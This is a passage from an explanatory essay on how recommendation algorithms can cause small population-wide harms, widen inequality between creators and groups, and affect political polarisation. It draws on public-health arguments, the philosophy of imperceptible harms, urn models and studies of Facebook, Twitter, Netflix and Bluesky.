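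Marmot also warns against dismissing a factor because it explains little of the variation between individuals. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation in deaths from lung cancer, partly because most smokers do not die of it. Yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. In an experiment on the invented ranking change, with half the participants in each group, the ranking would explain about 0.06% of the variation in hostility. A critic could fairly call that negligible as an explanation of why people differ, but it does not make the 284,000 extra cases negligible.

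Rose's prevention paradox is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each person who takes part. One reason is that a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. In the figures Rose used, mothers under 30 had a Down's syndrome risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but because they had 78% of all births, they had 51% of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over, whose individual risk was many times higher, had about 13% of the affected babies.

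Rose therefore distinguished two strategies of prevention. One finds and helps the people at highest risk, and the other shifts the whole distribution. A platform could respond to the ranking change by offering support to its most hostile users or by undoing the change. Undoing it would leave 284,000 fewer people above the line, but about 99.7% of users would be on the same side as before, and nobody would have much reason to thank the company.

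A population strategy is usually hard because millions of people have to change what they eat or drink, and each of them gains little from it. Platforms don't have this difficulty because they can change what everyone sees with one setting, though they have to give up whatever the old setting earned them.

In the example, 1 in 350 is the share of the population that the change pushed across the line, not each user's own chance of crossing it. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* questions whether an individual's risk is a real quantity that such a calculation measures. A user who started at the average had no chance of crossing, and one who started at 1.97 was certain to. An observer who knows nothing about a user's starting point should expect a 1 in 350 chance.

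### If nobody notices, is anybody harmed?

A critic might accept the arithmetic and still object that no user could feel a shift of 0.05, so it seems odd to say that the shift harmed anyone. Philosophers have debated this kind of objection for decades, mostly through a case that Derek Parfit invented in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In the version that Nefsky uses in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a machine with a thousand settings gives a victim electric shocks. Each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one notch. The victim cannot tell any two neighbouring settings apart, but the machine causes no pain at the bottom of the dial and excruciating pain at the top. Each "harmless torturer" can then defend himself as follows:

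1. Turning the dial one notch makes no difference that the victim can feel.
2. The only harm at stake is pain, and pain cannot get worse without feeling worse.
3. So no single turn makes the victim worse off.
4. An act that makes nobody worse off is not wrong.
5. So none of the torturers did anything wrong.

Almost everyone thinks the conclusion is absurd, so at least one of the premises must be false. The disagreement is over which.

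Parfit believed that pain can get imperceptibly worse. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, describes Parfit's fallback answer for people who find this hard to accept. On that answer, an act that makes nobody worse off can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Nefsky objects that this does not explain whose acts belong to the set. If turning the dial makes no difference to the pain, a torturer can deny being one of the people who caused it.

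In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to show that the defence rests on a false premise, because some of the turns must make a difference. He begins with cases that have a threshold. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who does not know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size triggers an extra order. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken raised and killed. If that harm outweighs the good of the meal, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can condemn the purchase even though it will probably make no difference.

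Kagan then argues that the torture machine also has a threshold. If the victim were asked "Are you in pain?" at every setting, the answer would be no at setting 0 and yes at setting 1,000. If no two neighbouring settings felt different, the answer could never change, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before. The difference may be slight, perhaps that the victim reports mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10, and someone who compares only those two settings may miss it. But the victim does feel it, so some torturers do cause pain, and any given torturer might be one of them.

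In her 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky denies that a change in a victim's answer proves a change in what the victim feels. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms (2013)*, a blog post defending Kagan's side, quotes her example of a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Because the meter has a margin of error, a fluctuation in the device or its surroundings, rather than the last tiny increase, probably determines when the display switches from 0 to 1. Similarly, a victim might first say "yes" at setting 412 because of a passing change in attention. Nefsky also doubts that every harm has a sharp boundary. For example, there may be no particular fish whose removal takes a lake's population from healthy to doomed.

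The blog post answers that, with the fluctuation held fixed, there must still be a lowest voltage at which the display would have switched, so an earlier increase made the difference. It also argues that "healthy" is a vague word for something that comes in degrees, since each fish that anglers remove may leave the population slightly less able to recover. This is persuasive for fish but less so for pain, because a change in what the meter displayed, or in what the victim said, does not show a change in what the victim felt. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr, 2024) similarly concludes that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case, but perhaps not one that anyone can perceive, so Kagan's conclusion does not follow for those who think that only perceptible differences matter.

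*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) avoids these disputes, and its argument is the closest to the example of the ranking change. It compares two lotteries that choose a setting for a victim. The first picks at random from 0 to 999. The second uses the same draw but adds one notch, so it picks from 1 to 1,000. The second lottery is obviously worse, because both give the same chance of every setting from 1 to 999, but the first includes a 1 in 1,000 chance of no pain and the second a 1 in 1,000 chance of agony. If no notch ever made things worse, adding one to every possible draw could not make the lottery worse.

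So the torturer's defence fails, because it needs two claims that cannot both be true. The first is that no notch makes things worse, and the second is that an act is permissible whenever it is guaranteed not to make things worse. Elga's argument does not require identifying which notch matters or trusting the victim's reports.

Elga points out that an earlier argument has the same structure but uses many people in place of many possible outcomes. In that argument, a thousand people each start at a different setting from 0 to 999, and everyone is turned up by one notch. Nobody can feel the difference, but the group now has someone in agony at setting 1,000 and no longer has anyone free of pain at setting 0, while the settings in between are as full as before. The ranking change has the same effect on a population spread along a bell curve. This version depends on principles for comparing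 the welfare of groups, which some philosophers dispute. Still, anyone who says that the shift harmed nobody has to explain how a population can end up with 284,000 more harmful cases and be no worse off.

If the line is only a label, it is reasonable to say that crossing it is not a harm, because someone at 2.01 is hardly different from someone at 1.96. But people already far above the line have moved further too, and if high levels of the trait are bad at all, the harm has to come from somewhere on the scale. Shrader-Frechette (1987) made a related criticism of Parfit, arguing that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects on many people better than his account does.

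### When one company turns every dial

Parfit's case is difficult partly because there are a thousand torturers, and accumulative harms such as Kernohan's example of car exhaust also have many contributors. Before anyone can say which driver emitted too much, somebody has to decide how much each may emit. Each driver can also say that the air would be just as bad if they alone stayed at home.

A company that changes the ranking for all its users cannot defend itself by saying that each change was imperceptible. Nobody would accept that defence from one person who turned a dial through a thousand notches, even if each notch did imperceptible harm. Spiekermann makes this point about carbon emissions. A short drive may have no perceptible effect, but a year of driving by the same person can be judged as one larger act. The puzzle is hard only when each contributor acts once. Nefsky's question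 about who belongs to the harmful group also does not arise when the group has one member.

Small shifts can add up on a platform that adjusts its ranking often. Suppose a company makes 20 changes over several years, each of which moves every user up by 0.05 standard deviations, and its analysts dismiss each effect as trivial. Together the changes move everyone up by a full standard deviation. The share of people above the line rises from 2.28% to 15.9%, or about 13.6 million more people per 100 million. Analysts who compare each version only with the one before would never see a shift larger than 0.05 standard deviations. To see the total, they would have to keep some users on the original ranking or measure the trait over the whole period.

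A single ranking change differs from Parfit's case in a second way. The torturers all act on the same victim, but the company gives one small push to each of millions of people. McMahan describes a similar case in which a thousand "Inflictors" each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people. No two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people feel a slight annoyance for eight hours. Assuming the torturers' shocks are also barely perceptible, each Inflictor causes as much total pain as each harmless torturer, but McMahan thinks what the Inflictors do is much less wrong. In his view, the wrongness of an act depends on both the total pain it causes and whether it contributes to a severe harm in some particular person.

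On this account, a platform that deprives each user of three minutes of sleep is like an Inflictor if everyone is otherwise well rested. If some users are already badly short of sleep, the platform adds to a severe harm. McMahan argues that the source of the rest of the harm makes no moral difference. Someone who knows that people are suffering from 999 insect bites, and gives them a small shock as painful as one bite, acts as wrongly as a torturer with 999 colleagues. So a company that knowingly adds to hostility is not excused because television stations and politicians caused most of it.

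McMahan's examples involve people who know what they are doing, but companies may not. A sample of 6,300 users per group is small for a large platform, but the experiment would not measure hostility if the company recorded only clicks and watch time. Whether the company should have measured more depends on how foreseeable the effect was.

The company may also reply that societies can absorb small shocks. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences (2020)* describes a similar argument about shopping. Supply chains contain buffers, so someone who knows how they work may be confident that one purchase is far from any threshold and that its expected effect is smaller than the average suggests. A country's institutions may have buffers too, and a slight rise in hostility might leave elections as secure as before. This is a good reason not to infer damage to democracy from a shift in a questionnaire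 score. The reply is weaker for harms to individuals, because 100 million users start from such different points that some are bound to be near any given threshold.

### Noise and benefits

A sceptic may instead doubt that the shift exists. An experiment with 6,300 people per group would usually detect a shift of 0.05, but it would give only a rough estimate of its size. If the estimate were exactly 0.05, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.015 to 0.085, which corresponds to between 82,000 and 500,000 extra people per 100 million. With a million people per group, that range would narrow to between about 267,000 and 300,000.

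A large sample reduces random error but not bias, and a small bias can produce a small apparent effect. Suppose 2% of the people on the old ranking drop out, and those who leave average two standard deviations above the mean. Their departure alone would make the old ranking look better by about 0.04 standard deviations, nearly all of the supposed shift. Testing many outcomes can also produce false alarms. Researchers who test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the ranking has no effect.

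Researchers could answer this sceptic by naming the outcome and the line before collecting data, tracking who drops out, and repeating the experiment on other users. They could also check whether a stronger version of the change has a larger effect and whether reversing the change removes the effect. If the effect fades after a week while the new ranking is still in place, the estimate of 284,000 applies only to that week. Even a well-run experiment may misstate the effect of changing the feed for everyone, because one participant's treatment can affect another's outcome (interference).

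An unchanged average can also hide a harm. Suppose a ranking change makes mild people milder and hostile people more hostile, so that the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 5%. About 2.84% of people are then above the line. That is roughly 565,000 more people per 100 million, twice the increase in the original example. An experiment that compared only averages would find no effect, however many people took part. To rule this out, researchers have to report the whole distribution, or at least how many people are at the extremes.

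The sceptic may accept the shift but argue that the new ranking's benefits outweigh it. This is consistent with Kagan's argument, under which an act is wrong only when its expected harm exceeds its expected good. In the example, there are about 350 users for every extra person above the line. If they all enjoy the new ranking a little more, the change does more harm than good only if one extra case outweighs their combined gains. That might well be true of a change that slightly improves cooking recommendations, but it might not be true of one that helps people find medical advice.

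To compare benefits with harms, researchers would have to measure both in the same experiment, in units that mean something to the people affected. Time spent on the app would be a poor measure, because people may spend longer on something they later regret. It would be better to ask users what they would pay to keep the new ranking, or whether they would choose it after learning its effects. Even then, adding up the benefits and harms would not settle whether it is fair for many people to gain a little at the expense of a few. Cambridge Public Health treats this as a real conflict, in which protecting the vulnerable and doing as much good as possible may require different policies.

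Remedies need the same scrutiny. Rose described a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its fatal complications affected only about 1 in 1,000 people a year. He was more willing to presume a measure was safe if it removed a harmful exposure than if it added a new treatment. By that reasoning, a platform that returns to its earlier ranking needs less proof of safety than one that adds a feature designed to make people less hostile. The presumption is weaker here than in medicine, though, because people also designed the earlier ranking, and it may have caused harms that nobody measured.

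## How recommendation can widen inequality between creators and groups

Inequality is a property of a distribution, the full set of figures for everyone in a group, so one musician's plays could not show which of the two imaginary towns was the unequal one. A rise in hostility, by contrast, happens in individual people, even when it is too small to prove in any one of them.

### The Gini coefficient

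The most common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. The calculation uses the gaps between people:

Gini = sum of the gaps between every pair ÷ (number of people² × average)

Suppose four creators get 10, 20, 30 and 140 plays a day, an average of 50. The six pairs have gaps of 10, 20, 130, 10, 120 and 110, which add up to 400. Dividing 400 by 4² × 50, or 800, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5.

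If one creator got all 200 plays, the coefficient would be 0.75, the highest possible value for four people. The maximum rises towards 1 as a group grows, so comparing groups of different sizes requires a correction.

Different distributions of plays can have the same coefficient. If two of the four creators got nothing and the other two got 100 plays each, it would again be 0.5. The coefficient also does not show who is at the bottom, or whether the same people are there every year.

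### A feedback loop as an urn

The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of self-reinforcing success. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing two colours, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. For a recommender, each colour is a creator, each ball is a past click, and each draw fills one new slot in somebody's feed. In this model, every slot produces a click, and a creator's chance of getting the next slot equals their share of past clicks.

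Suppose creator A has 60 clicks and creator B has 40. A gets the next slot with probability 0.6, so A's expected share afterwards is

(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) ÷ 101 = 60.6 ÷ 101 = 0.6

The same reasoning applies to every later slot, so A's expected share stays at 60%. On average, proportional feedback preserves a head start but does not increase it.

Individual outcomes can still be very unequal. Suppose A and B make equally good videos and start with one click each. Whoever gets the first slot then has two of the three clicks and a two-thirds chance of getting the next slot. After 100 slots, every possible split is equally likely, so A is as likely to have won 3 of them as 50. In the long run, there is a 50% chance that one creator has more than 75% of the clicks and a 20% chance that one has more than 90%.

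Early clicks matter most because each new click changes the creators' shares less as the total grows. A creator trailing 40 clicks to 60 has only about a 2% chance of finishing ahead, while one trailing 2 to 3 has a 31% chance. When four identical creators start with one click each, the eventual leader gets 52% of the clicks on average, and the last-place creator gets about 6%.

The result is very different if popular creators get a larger share of slots than their share of past clicks. The table shows what happens to the 60 to 40 lead when the chance of getting a slot is proportional to the square root of past clicks, to past clicks, or to the square of past clicks.

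| Chance of a slot is proportional to | A's chance of the next slot | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of clicks | 55% | Shares even out |
| Clicks | 60% | A random split that averages 60 to 40 |
| Square of clicks | 69% | One creator takes nearly everything |

*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* gives the general rule that one creator eventually gets every new slot if each creator's chance of getting the next one is proportional to their clicks raised to a power above 1. With squared clicks and a 60 to 40 start, that creator is almost always the one who was ahead. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe the transition to this outcome in more detail, including hierarchies that form when feedback is close to proportional.

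Engagement ranking can easily give a higher-scoring post a share of showings that is out of proportion to its score. In the invented feed with three posts, the cooking video scored 0.56 and the holiday photo 0.46, but the video got all 100,000 showings because each user looked only at the top post.

No single recommendation in the urn model looks biased. Under the proportional rule, an auditor who checked any slot would find that the odds exactly matched the creators' records. Even under the squared rule, a slot usually just goes to a popular creator. The auditor would need the whole history to see the gap between creators, and would have to compare several histories to see that it came from luck.

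### The Music Lab experiment

A real market's history happens only once, so the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several versions of an artificial market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, to a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

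The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,000 people each. In each experiment, they randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. Songs appeared in random order in the first experiment and in order of downloads in the second, which made popularity much more noticeable.

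In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. They were also more unequal with the ranked list than with the random order. A song's success also varied between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that almost any other result was possible.

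This is strong evidence that showing people what is popular can create inequality that their separate tastes would not. The effect could differ in size on a real platform, because the website ranked songs identically for everyone in a world, whereas a recommender personalises, and because the typical participant listened to only one song and downloaded none. The comparison between the two experiments is also less reliable than the comparisons within each, because the share of female participants rose from 36% to 74%, although the researchers doubt that this had much effect.

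*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed people an inverted popularity chart, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### Popularity bias in simulations

Recommenders that learn from past clicks have more data on popular items, which makes those items safer to recommend. These systems therefore tend to favour items that are already well known, which researchers call popularity bias. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of the term: how popular the recommended items are, how heavily recommendations concentrate on a few items, and how much more popular a user's recommendations are than the items that user normally chooses. A service that recommended only hits to people who normally choose hits would be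 biased by the first two definitions but not by the third. Only the second definition, concentration, directly measures inequality between creators.

Early simulations examined a related effect, homogenisation, in which users' choices become more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users and six ways of recommending items, with ten new items arriving at each step. Some systems learned once from users' behaviour, and others retrained at every step on choices that their own recommendations had influenced. Repeated retraining made users' behaviour more similar without making the items more useful to them, and the users who benefited least tended to be the most homogenised. Chaney and colleagues also found that two systems could homogenise users equally but distribute attention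 between items very differently, so inequality has to be measured separately from homogenisation.

In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) measured differences in visibility between users of a simulated social network. Their 1,000 agents posted, commented and reacted for 30 simulated days, responding to posts picked at random from feeds of 12. No post was better than any other, so differences in visibility came from the ranking rule, the network and luck.

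| How the feed chose posts | Gini, posts | Posts shown at least once | Gini, creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.68 | 38.5% | 0.32 |
| Most popular first | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.85 |
| Liked by users with similar likes | 0.20 | 99.4% | 0.26 |
| Mostly followed accounts, newest first | 0.57 | 93.1% | 0.37 |
| Mostly followed accounts, most popular first | 0.84 | 74.3% | 0.73 |

Ranking by popularity had almost the same effect as the strongest feedback in the urn model. More than two thirds of creators never appeared in anyone's feed. The correlation between a post's popularity two hours after publication and its later exposure was 0.98.

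Favouring followed accounts kept more posts in circulation, but it changed who benefited. When this was combined with popularity ranking, the best-connected creators reached up to 40 percentage points more of the population than with newest-first ranking. Having many connections gave no such advantage under network-wide popularity ranking. The moderating effect of following also weakened when the researchers enlarged the network to 10,000 agents.

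The low figures for the feed based on similar users show that a recommender need not concentrate exposure. This feed uses a form of collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of similar people. But Morini and colleagues warn against applying the result to real services, where collaborative filtering often favours popular items. In the simulation, likes were random and posts soon expired, so the method had no posts that stayed popular to learn from.

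Simulations can also test remedies. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, had a recommender show new items in ordered pairs, so that users compared them before any had built up a lead. This gave creators a fairer chance without making users less satisfied. But on data from a film-rating site, the benefit shrank as the existing bias grew. The same happens in the urn model, where an extra click changes little once a creator has thousands.

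### Gaps between groups

The urn model treats creators as interchangeable, but existing advantages often differ between social groups. Suppose a network has equal numbers of men and women, and every man has 60 followers while every woman has 40. If the software suggested accounts in proportion to their follower counts, men would get 60% of the suggestions. If it used the square of those counts, men would get 69%, even though it never used anyone's gender.

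A 2018 study of Instagram by Ana-Andreea Stoica and others reported a gender gap in suggestions of accounts to follow. According to NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers*, men made up 48% of the most influential 0.1% of accounts but received 74% of the recommendations. On those figures, men's accounts were recommended about three times as often as women's, on average. Stoica said the algorithms amplified an existing "glass ceiling" and did not create it. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a computer scientist's summary of the study, adds that recommendations made the disparity grow faster.

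Ferrara (2026) argues more generally, in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, that inequality in a network can emerge from the combination of who is connected to whom and what the software optimises. Checking predictions about people one at a time would therefore miss it.

Advertising systems can produce a gap between groups without any feedback loop. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an advert for careers in science and technology that the advertiser intended men and women to see equally. Fewer women saw it because advertisers compete to reach younger women, which raises the price of showing them adverts. If a view by a man cost one cent and a view by a woman cost two, $100 would buy 10,000 views by men or 5,000 by women, and software that looked for the cheapest views would choose men. Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern on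 other major platforms.

Muhammad Ali and others reported in 2019 that Facebook delivered some job adverts to audiences heavily skewed by gender and race, even when the advertiser specified the same audience for every advert.

Recommenders can disadvantage groups of users as well as groups of creators. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) analysed a recommender that can learn only a limited amount about people's tastes. It learns the majority's preferences first because they explain more of the data, so people with unusual tastes get popular items they don't want. A recommender they trained on data from the book site Goodreads behaved in roughly this way. When they altered the data to simulate many mainstream readers deliberately adding niche books to their shelves, recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, with very little loss of overall accuracy.

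### Measurements on live platforms

Evidence from working platforms is more mixed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used data that other researchers had collected from Twitter users in February 2023, capturing each user's engagement-ranked and reverse-chronological feeds at the same time. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, the ranked feeds contained posts from about 11,800 accounts, compared with 22,900 in the chronological feeds. Exposure was also more concentrated on a few accounts in the ranked feeds, which scored 0.46 on a measure of concentration, compared with 0.24 for the chronological feeds.

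Most of that difference came from one account. The measure compares every account with the most visible one, which in both feeds belonged to Elon Musk, Twitter's owner. Musk's posts appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 of the 376 users and in the chronological feeds of 94. Adding up the users each account reached gives similar totals for the next nine accounts in each type of feed (431 in the ranked feeds and 421 in the chronological ones), but the two groups were mostly different accounts. Six large news organisations were among the ten most visible accounts in the chronological feeds, but none made the ranked top ten.

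Efstratiou and colleagues describe what users saw and do not claim to have separated the algorithm's effect from users' own preferences, which a ranked feed partly reflects. Musk's account was also the most followed among participants. The data cover about two weeks during a change of ownership, so they are weak evidence about other platforms or the same platform today.

The largest recent experiment points the other way. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) covers 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One randomly chosen group kept the existing recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced during the test.

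The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each title's share of the total and adds the squares. For the four creators with 10, 20, 30 and 140 plays, the index is 0.525, compared with 0.25 if they had equal shares. On Netflix, the improvements reduced the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, so the company spread attention more widely without losing engagement.

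Aridor and colleagues explain the result through popularity bias. When a recommender cannot predict which less popular title a viewer would like, it recommends a hit instead. A better model needs less data to make a good match, so it recommends hits less often. The gains went mainly to titles between the top 5% and the bottom half in popularity. The bottom half gained almost nothing, probably because those titles still had too little data and too few potential fans.

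This is good evidence that improving a recommender can reduce concentration. Because both groups had a recommender, it does not show whether Netflix's recommender makes viewing more or less concentrated than having none, such as a catalogue in random order. All the authors worked for Netflix during the project, but the random assignment and large sample make the measured differences hard to dismiss. Netflix also selects its catalogue, unlike platforms where anyone can upload a video. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) notes that relatively few studies have addressed popularity bias on social and creator platforms.

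Earlier comparisons conflict as well. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which two collaborative filtering systems increased the variety of products each customer bought but reduced the variety of sales overall. For example, if ten people each read a different book and a recommender persuades them all to add the same bestseller, each person's reading becomes more varied, but one title now makes up half of everything read. In other studies, recommendations made overall consumption more diverse, including furniture sales at Wayfair and podcast listening among about 900,000 Spotify subscribers. Whether recommendation concentrates attention therefore depends on the system, the catalogue and what people would have used instead.

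### Telling luck from taste and quality

A very unequal distribution of attention is not by itself evidence against a recommender, because some songs are better than others and people share tastes. Attention can also concentrate for reasons unrelated to any particular ranking. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that a small share of users wrote a larger share of the comments in larger Reddit communities than in smaller ones, even after correcting the Gini coefficient for size.

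A feed that ranks posts by quality can still distribute attention unequally. In the simulations in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026), this ranking produced some of the most unequal attention when every account was equally well connected. It produced some of the least unequal attention when a few accounts had far more connections than the rest, presumably because good posts from obscure accounts could compete.

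The Music Lab suggests how a platform could separate these explanations. It would divide users at random into several worlds and train a separate recommender on the clicks from each one. Another group would see items in random order, or at least in an order that did not depend on popularity. New creators would enter every world at the same time with no clicks. The results could then look like this:

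| Who leads | Size of the gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same creators everywhere | Equal with and without the recommender | Taste or quality |
| The same creators everywhere | Wider with the recommender | The recommender amplifies existing preferences |
| Different creators in each world | Wider with the recommender | Feedback acting on early luck |

Real results would probably be a mixture, as they were for the 48 songs. The test also couldn't separate taste from prejudice, because it defines "quality" as what people choose when they can't see others' choices. If listeners are prejudiced against female musicians, men could lead in every world, and anyone using the table would attribute their lead to taste.

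Outsiders cannot run such a test because only the platform can assign users to different recommenders. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that researchers without a platform's cooperation can describe who gets exposure but should draw only bounded, correlational conclusions about it.

### From exposure to income

Exposure matters mainly because creators can earn income from it. Jaoua and colleagues state that professional creators' income depends largely on views and followers, which depend on the recommender. Schirmer and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon Music, argue that popularity bias reduces the livelihoods of less popular creators because services usually pay by consumption. Both arguments are plausible, but neither group measured earnings. Efstratiou and colleagues counted appearances in feeds, the Music Lab measured downloads, and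 the Netflix experiment measured plays, so these studies do not establish that recommenders widen income inequality.

How unequal exposure affects creators' incomes depends on how they are paid and what else they earn. The four creators with 10, 20, 30 and 140 plays have an exposure Gini of 0.5. If a service pays $1 per play, their income from the service has the same Gini. If it pays only creators with at least 25 plays, the incomes are $0, $0, $30 and $140, and the Gini rises to 0.66. If all four also earn $50 a day from teaching and the service pays for every play, the Gini of their total income is 0.25. To show that a recommender changed incomes, researchers would need creators' earnings from all sources and a comparison with what they would have earned under a different ranking.

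They would also have to keep track of creators who give up and leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical platform on which one creator gets 95% of the exposure, a second gets about 5% and a third gets none. The last two are very likely to leave. Guaranteeing each creator a minimum amount of exposure would keep the second, who has a small audience, but it would also force the system to recommend the third, whose work has little value for any user.

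A platform can look fairer when creators leave. Suppose that two of four creators quit, those with 10 and 20 plays. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.5 for all four to 0.32 for the two who remain, but it rises to 0.66 if those who left are counted as having zero plays.

Job adverts are more directly tied to opportunity than plays are, since people can't apply for a job they have never heard of. But showing an advert to a skewed audience doesn't necessarily lead to skewed hiring. Some of the women who missed an advert on one site may have seen the job elsewhere, and many who saw it would not have applied. To link delivery to employment, researchers would need to assign the delivery rule at random and track applications and hires for the same vacancies.

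## Whether recommendation algorithms increase political polarisation

A platform can measure inequality between creators from its own logs, but much of polarisation lies in what people think and feel, so researchers have to ask them about it. Researchers also have to decide what to ask, because "polarisation" can mean dislike, disagreement or separation, and a change to a feed may affect one of these without affecting the others.

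### Dislike, disagreement and separation

Affective polarisation is dislike of supporters of the opposing party. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 30 has a gap of 50 degrees. Some researchers report this gap, and others report only the rating of the other side. The choice matters because the gap also widens when people grow fonder of their own side and their feelings about the other side don't change.

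Ranking posts by engagement could increase dislike between supporters of opposing parties by favouring hostile posts. If insults about the other party draw more replies than mild remarks, a feed that ranks by predicted replies will show more insults, and readers may come to judge all of a party's supporters by the rudest ones.

Issue polarisation is the distance between people's opinions on a policy. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), Democrats average 0.3 and Republicans average 0.7, so the distance is 0.4. If everyone moves 0.05 to the right, the distance is still 0.4, so a feed can change people's opinions without polarising them. If only the Republicans move, the distance grows to 0.45.

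*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which recommendations might push opinions apart. A filter bubble keeps offering the same kind of material, while in a rabbit hole the material also becomes more extreme as the user continues.

In late 2020, about half of what American adults saw on Facebook came from politically like-minded sources and less than 15% from sources with opposing views, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. Recommendation algorithms could produce this pattern if users click mostly on posts they agree with and are then shown more of them. But people also choose their friends and the pages they follow, so a one-sided feed does not prove that the algorithm caused the imbalance. A one-sided feed also does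 not necessarily make people more extreme or more hostile.

### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other party, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that party. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

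The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the angry and hostile content but may have increased the share of posts that agreed with the user's politics, so a change meant to reduce dislike of the other party could make segregation worse. The audit recorded how people felt about particular posts, so it can't show whether the posts had a lasting effect on their feelings about the other party.

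Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. A team led by William Brady ran it around the 2024 American election, randomly assigning 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that reduced the influence of very frequent posters and of toxic posts. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

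People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. But they did not post, like or share differently, and seeing their network as more hostile does not mean they became more hostile themselves. Bluesky's users lean left, so the effect could differ on a more politically mixed platform. The two studies make it likely that engagement ranking shows people more hostility, but how that hostility affects them is harder to establish.

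### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known attempt to test this took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, the platforms' owner. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a randomly chosen group of consenting users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months.

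The change greatly affected what people saw and did. They spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet neither issue polarisation nor affective polarisation changed significantly.

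Related experiments also found no effect on polarisation. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the filter-bubble idea more directly by demoting posts from like-minded sources in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Other teams limited reshared posts or removed political adverts, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), found that average users saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, because exposure was highly concentrated, and also found no effect on attitudes.

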